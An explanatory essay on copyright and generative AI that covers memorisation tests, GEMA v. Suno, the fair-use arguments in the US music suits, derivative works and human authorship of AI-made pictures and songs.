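Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts, and a style consists largely of methods. If one painter could own short, broken brushstrokes, the other Impressionists would have needed permission to use them. A photograph repainted in a living illustrator's colours and textures therefore doesn't infringe copyright just because people recognise the style. It might infringe if it also included a distinctive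 figure copied from one of the illustrator's pictures.

The line between a song's style and its protected content is harder to draw in music, because both consist of notes and rhythms. Munich Regional Court I (2026), which had to apply US law in a case against Suno, explained that anyone can use a common chord progression or other features typical of a genre, but that copyright can cover a creative selection and arrangement of them.

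American judges disagree about how far copyright protects the general feel of a song. In 2018 an appeals court upheld a jury's verdict that "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that the decision let Gaye's family "copyright a musical style".

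Most recorded songs have two copyrights, one in the composition and a narrower one in the recording. Under section 114(b), the owner of a recording can't stop someone from making a new one that consists entirely of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted ...". A covers band can therefore match every drum fill on a Taylor Swift record, as long as it has a licence for the song.

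The same rule probably covers an AI-generated birthday song that contains no sound taken from Swift's recordings, however much it resembles them. A label could reply that a model trained on those recordings doesn't produce its sounds independently.

Record companies own recordings, so their safest claim is that an AI company copied the files for training. Composers can also object to the songs the model generates, because a new recording of an old melody still copies the melody.

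### Where the copies might be

An AI company may copy a work at four points:

1. It gathers the works, for example by downloading them.
2. It trains a model on them, which involves converting the files, sorting them into sets and keeping backups.
3. The finished model may hold some of the works in its weights.
4. The model may reproduce a work in its output.

The first two points usually involve copies in the ordinary sense, and AI companies mostly argue that the law permits them. The third is more contentious because a model doesn't contain audio files that someone could find by opening it. Whether it contains a copy depends on whether it has memorised a training work, meaning that it retains the work closely enough to reproduce it.

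### How researchers test for memorisation

Researchers who know what a model was trained on can give it a simple prompt and compare the output with the training data. For pictures, they can measure the average difference between pixels. Music models discard some detail when they turn sound into codes, so researchers compare music more loosely, by scoring the similarity of melody, rhythm and harmony and by asking people to listen.

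Another method measures how well the model predicts a work, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of codes in the work, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the code that actually came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of Jukebox's 2,048 codes would have a perplexity of 2,048. If it gave every correct code a probability of ½, the perplexity would be 2. If a song has a much lower perplexity than similar songs outside the training data, the model has probably memorised it.

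In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether an image generator reproduces its training pictures. They took captions for 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in all. They found near-copies of 109 training pictures, about 0.03% of those they tried. Their method worked best on pictures that appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

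That low figure reflects a strict test. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues used a looser one that also counted copied objects and backgrounds. They compared 9,000 generated pictures with 12 million of the training pictures and found a strong match for about 1.9% of the generated ones.

Google's researchers tested whether their music model, MusicLM, copied its training songs by giving it up to ten seconds of a song and comparing the next five seconds it generated with the original. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly at the level of the codes for melody and rhythm, and about 1% matched approximately. Even a much lower rate could produce many copies on a popular service. Suno's users make roughly 7 million songs a day, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026), so if one in 100,000 copied an existing song, there would be 70 copies a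 day.

OpenAI's researchers heard no close copies when they tested Jukebox informally, but they didn't report how many versions they checked. If a model reproduces a song with probability p on each attempt, the chance of k attempts producing no copy is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If Jukebox had a 1 in 176 chance of copying a song on each attempt, the chance of seeing no copies in ten attempts would be about 0.94, so the researchers would probably have missed the copying. Their finding is reasonable evidence that Jukebox didn't copy songs routinely, but it doesn't rule out occasional copies.

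Suno's older models did worse in *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Jaechul Roh and colleagues. The researchers gave Suno nonsense lyrics that imitated the sounds and rhymes of a famous song, such as "Bob's confetti" for "mom's spaghetti" in Eminem's "Lose Yourself". The resulting music closely resembled the original. Suno has said that its filters reliably block copyrighted lyrics that users enter word for word, but nonsense lyrics could get past such a filter.

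### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. It sued Suno in Munich in January 2025 and won most of its case on 31 July 2026. The case concerned two of Suno's older models, versions 3.5 and 4, and the music, but not the lyrics, of six works.

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno chooses partly at random, so they entered the same request several times:

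| Song | Style requested | Identical requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5", chorus only | Latino pop | 4 |

These numbers don't show how often Suno copied a song. GEMA submitted one output for each song and said it had picked the most blatant of several infringing ones. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* describes the outputs as indistinguishable from the originals, but the judges only had to find that an ordinary listener would recognise the songs.

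Suno agreed that it had trained on all six. It argued that the lyrics had steered the model towards the originals, because words largely determine the rhythm and shape of a melody. The judges replied that the same words can fit a slow ballad or a fast dance song, and that lyrics don't specify a melody or chords.

The judges' argument is convincing about melody and harmony, but less so about rhythm, because the syllables limit where the notes can fall. Giving the same lyrics to a model that had never trained on the songs would have provided a control and made the evidence stronger. The court refused Suno's request for an independent expert, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the similarities.

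Suno itself had supplied much of the explanation for memorisation. It told the court that when training data contains several versions of a song, a model learns a strong link between the song's title or lyrics and its key and rhythm, so a user who types the lyrics gets similar music. Suno called this learning patterns, but learning a pattern that belongs to only one song is hard to distinguish from memorising the song.

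The court found four infringements:

1. Suno copied the songs in the United States to train its models.
2. It stored copies of them in the models, on servers in Germany.
3. It communicated the songs to the German public by offering a service that could produce them.
4. It copied and communicated altered versions of the songs in its outputs.

In its third and fourth findings, the court held Suno responsible instead of the user. It reasoned that Suno had chosen the training data and designed the model, while the user's simple request didn't determine the music.

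GEMA lost on one point, its claim that Suno made the songs "available to the public", which requires that people can get them whenever they choose. According to *KI-Flash* (2026), a summary by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the judges didn't think a service met that test if it might need 176 requests to produce a song.

### The comparison with compressed files

To rule on the second infringement, the judges had to decide whether a list of weights can be a copy of a song. Suno said that its weights held general patterns and didn't have room for even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that the models contained six songs. If a company trains on ten million recordings, 1% is 100,000, so a model without room for that many could still contain thousands.

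Suno also argued that a copy must have a stable, identifiable place in storage. The judges compared the model to an MP3, which permanently discards some of the sound but still counts as a copy, and to a progressive JPEG, which scatters a picture's information throughout the file. In their view, a song can likewise be spread across a model's weights, and the law doesn't require any single weight to represent a recognisable part of it.

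The comparison with an MP3 fits the lost detail and scattered storage well, but it fits retrieval less well. A music player produces the same song from an MP3 every time, whereas Suno might need many attempts to reproduce one. The judges answered that the model's calculations are repeatable and that chance enters only when the program then chooses among the likely codes. They added that European law covers copies in any form and doesn't require repeatable playback.

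European law also lets companies copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception can cover the preparation of training data. But it held that memorising a song goes beyond analysis, because the model keeps part of the song itself.

### Remedies and Suno's response

The court ordered Suno to stop the infringements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Suno must also tell GEMA how much it earned from four of the songs and pay damages, which the court has yet to calculate. "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" are not part of that order, apparently because one of their three writers had not signed an agreement with GEMA. If the judgment becomes final, GEMA can publish the result in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense.

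The order concerns models that Suno retired in September, so it doesn't establish that v6 contains any of the songs. Its main practical effect may be to push Suno towards a licence, which GEMA says it wants.

DW reported that Suno disagreed with the ruling and said it would consider its options, including an appeal. The deadline for an appeal had not passed on 7 September, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). No appeal appears to have been made public by early December.

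The Munich judges ruled on training in the United States by relying on a German law that lets a collecting society such as GEMA bring related claims together in one court. Other rights holders, including musicians, can't use this route, as Reed Smith notes in *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*.

### Two other European rulings

The same Munich court had already ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025. That case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, according to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) reports that ChatGPT returned complete lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", in response to very simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models stored copies of the lyrics.

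Memorisation was easier to show in that case because anyone can compare two texts word by word, while two versions of a melody may differ in key, speed and instruments. GEMA says OpenAI has appealed to a higher court in Munich.

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued over Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

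The courts in the Getty and GEMA cases answered different questions, although The Freelance says the Munich court "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have infringed copyright. It did not argue that the model's weights contained its photographs. GEMA claimed that the model in its case contained particular songs, and submitted outputs to prove it.

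The London ruling also did not decide whether copies made during training or in the model's outputs infringed copyright, because Getty had dropped both claims. It dropped the training claim because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over pictures in which early versions of the model had reproduced its watermark. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

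### How fair use applies to music

In the United States, an AI company's main defence is fair use. Applied to a song service, its four factors produce roughly these arguments:

| Factor | For the service | For the rights owner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | Training finds patterns and leads to new music | The service is commercial, and its songs serve the same purpose as the originals |
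| Nature of the works | The songs were already public | Music is highly creative |
| Amount copied | A model needs whole songs to learn how music develops | The company copied entire songs, and some came out again |
| Effect on the market | Users rarely treat the output as a replacement | Copies, lost licence fees and floods of new songs reduce musicians' income |

In *GEMA v. Suno*, the Munich judges found that all four factors weighed against Suno. They agreed that training a music model can be transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose, but not when the model produces close copies of the songs. They also considered it bad faith for Suno to bypass the rolling cipher, which YouTube uses to make downloading difficult. On the market factor, they cited online tutorials for making AI covers with Suno and a post by one of Suno's investors, who said she now did most of her listening on Suno.

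US courts don't have to follow this reasoning, and they might weigh the outputs differently. Suno had argued that infringing outputs were extremely rare and so didn't change the purpose of its training. The Munich judges looked only at six songs that the models had reproduced. A US judge considering thousands of songs could decide that training on most of them was fair use and that a company should pay separately for any copies its model produces.

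Two American rulings from June 2025 support parts of that approach. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the language model Claude. The judge held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. He stressed that the authors hadn't claimed the model produced copies of their books. Anthropic later settled for more than $1.4 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. SKW Schwarz says the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

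In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta, whose model could reproduce no more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books. But he added that a company would have a weaker case if its model were designed to create works that compete with its training data. That description fits a song service better than a general language model, which can also write emails or computer code.

### The argument about market dilution

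The *Kadrey* judge thought the authors suing Meta might have won with evidence of market dilution, the theory that a model can harm a market by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copies an original. Meta won this point because the authors presented no useful evidence of such harm. The *Bartz* judge rejected the theory and compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

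The US Copyright Office supported the dilution argument in an advisory report on AI training in May 2025, though it acknowledged that the argument was "uncharted territory". It regarded training on recordings to generate competing recordings as modestly transformative at best. The Office expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not, and recommended giving the licensing market time to develop.

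Streaming makes dilution unusually easy to measure, because many services divide a pool of money according to plays:

artist's payment = pool × artist's plays / all plays

If the royalty pool stays the same size, every play of an AI song slightly reduces other artists' payments. At the rates Deezer reported, genuine listening to AI music would be about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays, so an artist who would otherwise earn €1,000 would lose about €1.50 to €4.50. These losses look small at present, but the fourth fair-use factor also covers harm that would follow if the practice became widespread. The calculation leaves out composers who lose commissions for advertisements or films.

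Suno can also argue that because Section 114(b) lets anyone imitate a recording, a court shouldn't count competition from lawful imitations as harm. The labels can answer that Congress allowed people to make new sounds, not to copy millions of recordings to do so. Scale also matters, because a covers band can't release thousands of songs a day.

### The labels' suits against Suno

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024 over 560 recordings. Warner has since settled, but the case continues and will probably produce an important ruling on music and fair use. The parties have until 22 June 2027 to ask the judge to decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

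Universal and Sony say they listed only 560 recordings in their first suit against Suno because the company wouldn't disclose what it had trained on. After gaining access to the training data, they asked to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused in August 2026 and suggested a separate case. On 18 September, the labels filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026).

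Suno could owe far more for 60,202 recordings than for 560. US law allows a court to award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 560 recordings, the most Suno could owe is $84 million. For 60,202, it could owe between about $45 million and $9 billion, assuming that the labels won on every recording and that every recording qualified for these awards.

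In its reply to the second suit, Suno admitted that it downloaded audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP and trained on millions of recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It denies that this was unlawful, claiming fair use and arguing that the labels are misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

The downloading could be illegal even if training is fair use. The labels claim that by bypassing YouTube's rolling cipher, Suno broke section 1201(a), a separate law against getting around technology that controls access to a work. Suno argued in Munich that the cipher only prevents copying and doesn't control access, since anyone can watch YouTube for free. The judges disagreed, citing several American decisions.

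The second suit also concerns whether Suno trained v6 on unlicensed music. On 30 October, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the suit until he rules on fair use in the first one. No decision on that request appears to have become public by early December. A pause would save both sides from arguing the same points twice, but it could postpone any ruling on whether the "licensed" models were trained without Universal's and Sony's recordings.

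### Related suits over music and pictures

Sony is pursuing a similar pair of cases against Udio in New York. It first sued in 2024 and sued again in July 2026, when it was the only major label without a Udio deal (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). The second suit covers thousands of recordings and followed a failed attempt to expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

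The Express Tribune reported in 2026 that Eminem's publisher had also sued Suno. Publishers usually control compositions, which section 114(b) doesn't affect. A publisher can therefore object to an AI song that repeats a melody even when every sound in it is new.

The best-known American case about pictures is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which three artists filed in January 2023. Greg Rutkowski, whose name appeared in many Stable Diffusion prompts, joined them later that year. The defendants include Stability AI and the image service Midjourney. In August 2024 the judge let the main copyright claims continue, including the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of the artists' work. He decided only that the claim was plausible, so the artists still had to prove it.

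## Derivative works and authorship of the result

Even if a company trained its model lawfully, a picture or song from that model can infringe the copyright in an earlier work. US copyright owners control derivative works as well as exact copies. The Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, a musical arrangement or an art reproduction. The definition also covers "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted."

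To prove that a derivative work infringes, a copyright owner must show that the later artist copied the earlier work and that the two are substantially similar in what copyright protects. Courts require this because the phrase "based upon" in the definition of a derivative work, taken literally, would cover every painting that owes something to another. Federal courts in New York usually ask whether an ordinary observer would recognise the second work as a copy. Those in California first compare the protected elements one by one, then consider the overall impression. A shared style isn't enough to prove infringement in either place.

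An AI user could infringe the copyright in a picture they have never seen, because the law doesn't require intent. If the picture was in the training data, the user would also find it hard to argue that the similarity was a coincidence.

### Four outputs

| Output | What it copies | What it only resembles | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph repainted in a painter's style | The photograph | The painter's pictures, unless a figure or other detail carries over | The photographer's |
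| A new picture in a painter's style | Nothing, unless the model reproduces a picture | The painter's pictures | Usually nobody's |
| An existing song in a cloned voice | The song, and sometimes a recording of it | The target singer's recordings | The songwriter's, sometimes the label's, and often the singer's |
| A new song in a singer's manner | Nothing, unless the model reproduces a song | The singer's songs and recordings | Usually nobody's, but often the singer's if the voice is recognisable |

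Style transfer keeps a photograph's content, including the photographer's choices of angle and framing. A gift-giver who took the holiday photograph needs nobody's permission to repaint it in the style of Van Gogh, whose paintings are out of copyright. If a professional took it, the gift-giver may need the professional's permission. If the style comes from a living painter's work and a figure from the painting appears in the result, the result could be a derivative work of the painting too.

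A new picture in someone's style usually does not infringe copyright unless it copies specific elements of their work. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a film poster imitated Saul Steinberg's New Yorker cover of the world as seen from Manhattan. The judge held that anyone could use the idea of a New Yorker's shrunken view of the world, but that the poster had also copied details such as individual buildings. By the same reasoning, a family portrait in the Ghibli style copies no particular work, but adding Totoro would copy a character.

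An artist who can show only a general likeness will struggle to prove infringement. A freelance artist claimed that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make covers for Sandra Brown's novels that were derivative of copyrighted art. A New York judge dismissed the claim because the artist hadn't shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

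An existing song in a cloned voice is the most complicated of the four cases. US law lets anyone release an audio cover of a published song if they follow a set procedure, pay the songwriter a fixed royalty, and keep the song's basic melody and character. That licence doesn't cover video, so a TikTok clip needs the publisher's agreement.

The label's rights depend on how the user made the cover. The user needs the label's permission to keep the original backing track, but not to sing over a new one, because that takes no sound from the label's recording. The law is less clear when someone converts the vocal from a hit record into another singer's voice. The owner of a recording controls versions in which its actual sounds are "rearranged, remixed, or otherwise altered in sequence or quality". A label could argue that conversion alters the sounds, and the user could reply that the program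 generates new audio instead.

When a model generates a new song in a singer's style, the main copyright risk is that it reproduces a memorised melody, which is hard for a user to spot. An app that identifies recordings could easily miss an old tune in a new recording. Playing the song to a fan of the singer may work better.

### Warhol's portrait of Prince

Defenders of restyled pictures often argue that a new style makes a new work. The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984, Vanity Fair paid her $400 to use the photograph once as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made that illustration and 15 other pictures from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation charged the magazine company Condé Nast $10,000 to put one of those other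 pictures, *Orange Prince*, on a cover, and Goldsmith received nothing.

The foundation claimed fair use, arguing that Warhol had turned a vulnerable young man into an icon. The court ruled against it, seven to two. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that magazines could use to illustrate articles about him. Justice Sotomayor reasoned that if new meaning or expression were enough, the right to control derivative works would be worth little, since a film of a novel also adds new expression. The foundation needed a reason for using Goldsmith's photograph in particular, such as commenting on it.

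The decision covers only the first fair-use factor and only the 2016 licence. It doesn't settle whether Warhol was entitled to make the pictures or whether a museum can show them. In her dissent, Justice Kagan complained that the majority treated Warhol like an Instagram filter.

That complaint is weaker when the picture does come from something like a filter. Warhol cropped and flattened the photograph, traced over it and chose the colours. If that work didn't excuse licensing the result, a company that restyles a photographer's portrait with one setting and sells it to magazines has little chance of being excused. Someone who restyles a portrait as a single private gift is in a much better position, because nothing is sold and the photographer probably loses no sales.

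Paintings made by hand can also lead to claims of copying. A photographer has sued over a painting, valued at up to $2 million, that he says recreates his picture of the Oasis brothers (Law360's *Painter, Sotheby's Sued Over 'Slavish Copy' Of Oasis Photo*).

### Pastiche in Europe

European copyright law has no general fair-use rule but has an exception for "caricature, parody or pastiche". The Grand Chamber of the EU Court of Justice defined pastiche in *Pelham II* in April 2026 (The IPKat, *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche*, 2026). The dispute is over a rhythm of about two seconds from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977), which the producer Moses Pelham looped under a rap song 20 years later.

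Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026) sets out the court's test for pastiche, which is not a catch-all exception. The new work must evoke existing works while being noticeably different from them, and it must use their protected elements in a "recognisable artistic or creative dialogue" with them.

The exception matters only when protected elements carry over, so somebody who borrows only a style doesn't need it. An open tribute that puts a family into a recognisable Ghibli scene might qualify. A cover that changes only the singer's voice probably wouldn't, since the song is the same. A memorised melody that turns up in a Suno song without the user noticing probably wouldn't qualify either, because it is hard to see accidental copying as dialogue with the original.

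The court wants judges to assess these things objectively, which may help AI users, who wouldn't have to prove what they were thinking. It is unclear whether judges will find a creative dialogue in a picture that someone requested in one sentence.

### Why US law requires a human author

Someone who restyles a photograph may need the photographer's permission and still get no copyright in the restyling, because US copyright law protects only what a human created.

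In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The court pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only for people. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow or children. Earlier courts had rejected copyright claims over a monkey's photographs and a wildflower garden.

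The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Declining a case isn't a ruling on it, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* overstates the law when it argues that the denial "essentially applies this principle nationwide". Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the court could take up the question later. In practice, the lack of a Supreme Court ruling makes little difference, because the Copyright Office applies the rule to every application it receives.

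The case has little bearing on ordinary users, because Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author himself. The judges therefore didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

### Prompts, selection and editing

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addressed that question in January 2025, after the Office received more than 10,000 public comments. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the Office concluded that prompts alone don't make someone an author, because they convey ideas and the model determines how those ideas are expressed. But people can own their creative selection or arrangement of AI material, their creative changes to it, and any work of their own that remains perceptible in the result.

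In an example from the U.S. Copyright Office, a user asks for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style, and the model determines the words, rhymes and structure. Someone who writes the lyrics of a birthday song and has Suno set them to music owns the lyrics but probably not the tune. The Office registered Randy Travis's "Where That Came From", even though its vocal was made with voice conversion.

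The main test of this approach is *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He entered prompts at least 624 times, picked an image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The US Copyright Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the image from Midjourney, but he refused and sued.

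In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers compare Allen to a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one. They argue that effort doesn't count and that nothing in the record shows his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th.

Selection alone conveys little information. Midjourney returned four images per prompt, so Allen chose from roughly 2,500. Picking one from 2,500 takes about 11 bits, as much as a single Jukebox code. But bits don't measure creativity, and a photographer who picks one frame from a long shoot easily gets copyright in it.

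Allen also argues that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a large part in the picture. The government answers that they earn it through choices such as pose, lighting and background. That answer fits a studio portrait better than a lucky snapshot, so Allen has a point about the double standard. But the double standard might equally justify giving snapshots less protection.

Both sides in *Allen v Perlmutter* had finished their written arguments by May 2026, but the Artificial Inventor Project's timeline still listed no ruling at the end of August. Even a clear ruling may not settle much for current users, because the government's lawyers say the case doesn't concern newer models that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English.

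### A photograph repainted after *The Starry Night*

Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and gave the photo to RAGHAV, a style-transfer app, along with *The Starry Night* and a number setting the strength of the effect. The U.S. Copyright Office refused three times to register the result, *Suryast*, the last time in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023).

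Sahni argued that he was responsible for the sunset, the clouds, the outline of the building and a composition with sky in the upper two-thirds. The Office's review board replied that RAGHAV, not Sahni, had controlled where those things would appear and in what colours. The board is right about the colours but unconvincing about the positions, because Sahni determined where the building would appear when he pointed his camera.

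The board's better argument was that the photograph is a separate work with its own copyright, so only the additions mattered. Sahni contributed to those by choosing a painting, which the board treated as an idea, and a number, which it treated as trivial. He may therefore have lost less than it seems, because anyone who copies *Suryast* closely also copies the composition of his photograph, and he can still object to that.

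Sahni sued in California on 8 May 2026. According to IP & Media Law Updates, his facts may be stronger than Allen's, because he started with his own picture and it is unclear what the Office would want him to disclaim. If he wins, the Office may only have to reconsider his application with more attention to the details.

### Britain and China

When a computer generates a work with no human author, British law treats the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken" as the author (Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 9(3)). Copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the usual term of the author's life plus 70 years.

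It is often unclear who that person is. In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), an English judge held that the designer of an arcade pool game, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. A developer could cite that case against a Suno user. But the designer had created the artwork that appeared in the game, while Suno's developers had no particular birthday song in mind. In December 2024 the British government said it was inclined to abolish the rule unless someone produced evidence that it was useful.

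In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man surnamed Li was the author of a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, because his prompts, settings and repeated adjustments reflected his own aesthetic choices. A blogger had used the picture, which showed a young woman, without permission, and the court awarded Li 500 yuan, about $70. The US Copyright Office would probably have rejected Li's claim to authorship.

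Chinese courts have since asked for more proof. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection to a designer who had used Midjourney to make pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. That year the Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim from someone who couldn't produce records of how he had made a picture. Users in China who want copyright should therefore save their prompts and drafts.

### Four candidates for authorship

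The law doesn't settle who deserves to be called the author. In one common view, the author is whoever made the choices that gave a work its form. The philosopher Michel Foucault suggested another view in "What Is an Author?" (1969). He treated authorship as a role that societies assign to group works together and hold someone responsible for them. The person responsible for a work can be someone who made few of the choices that shaped it. For example, a user who publishes a racist song generated from a one-line prompt is responsible for publishing it, even if the user chose almost nothing in the music.

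A user who writes a short request resembles a patron. Pope Julius II commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling, but nobody thinks he painted it. The conceptual artist Sol LeWitt also had other people draw his wall drawings, but his written instructions largely determined what counted as a correct drawing, whereas thousands of very different songs would satisfy "country pop with a female singer". The comparison with a patron is imperfect, because a patron hires a painter, who is the author, while an image generator has no person in that role.

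A session musician can play on a record without becoming its author, but only if somebody else wrote the part. Matthew Fisher, who played the organ on Procol Harum's "A Whiter Shade of Pale", won a 40% share of the copyright in the music almost 40 years later because he had composed the organ part. Defenders of Suno users might compare the software to a session musician, but a person who did what Suno does would have a claim to nearly all the music. The comparison suits voice conversion much better, and Ghostwriter was clearly the author of "Heart on My Sleeve", despite the borrowed voices.

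The imitated artist has a weak claim to authorship. Han van Meegeren, who painted new "Vermeers" in the 1930s and sold them as genuine, was still their author. A fake New Yorker cartoon with a real cartoonist's signature also deceives people about who made it, unlike a birthday picture that the giver openly describes as AI-made. Still, van Meegeren had to learn to paint, whereas Jukebox could not have produced a song imitating Sinatra without training on Sinatra's recordings. This dependence on the recordings is a good reason to pay or credit the artist, but US law treats people as joint authors only if they intended to combine their work.

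Developers choose the training data and design the model, which affects every output but does not determine any particular one. Most of them resemble camera makers in this respect. Prisma Labs had a somewhat better claim to authorship because it decided what each filter would look like.

People who put substantial work into the result are most like remixers. Robin Sloan and Jesse Solomon Clark threw away most of Jukebox's output and built songs around the rest. Unlike remixers, they could not tell whose permission to ask for.

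| Use | What the person decides | Closest comparison | Likely author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer on one's own photograph | The photograph, the painting and the strength | Remixer, with much less to do | The user for the photograph, nobody for the restyling |
| One request to an image generator | The subject and the style | Patron | Nobody |
| *Shadow Planet*, made with Jukebox | The openings, the selection and the structure | Remixer | Sloan and Clark |
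| Singing voice conversion | The song and the performance | Session singer | The songwriter and the guide singer |
| One description given to Suno | The mood and the genre | Patron | Nobody for the music, the user for any lyrics they wrote |

A generated work may have no author, and people already admire shells and sunsets without looking for one. This is harder to accept for a song, because the words appear to come from someone. A relative who hears "I'll always love you" in a generated birthday song will take it as a message from the giver. The giver adopted the words without writing them, as people do with a greeting card.

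### Royalties, charts and credits

A song without an author can still earn money, because streaming services pay under contracts with distributors whether or not a court would find that somebody wrote it. However, the uploader can't stop other people from copying it. In October 2025 the North American royalty societies ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN announced that they would register songs made partly with AI but not songs made entirely by it. A user who wrote the lyrics could therefore register the song, but typing only a description would not be enough. With a cloned-voice cover, the songwriter earns royalties as usual, but the imitated singer needs a separate agreement, such as the one Grimes offered, to be paid.

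Charts count sales and plays, so a song doesn't need an author to chart either. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads. But in January 2026 Sweden's official chart excluded a popular song because it was mainly AI-generated. To apply such a rule, a chart's compilers must decide how much human work is enough, as the Copyright Office does, but they usually have less information about how the song was made.

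Credits could be more precise. The Copyright Office lets applicants claim their own contribution and describe the rest briefly, for example as "music generated by artificial intelligence". The giver of the birthday song could likewise take credit for the words, credit Suno for the music, and say that the voice imitates Taylor Swift and that she had no part in it.
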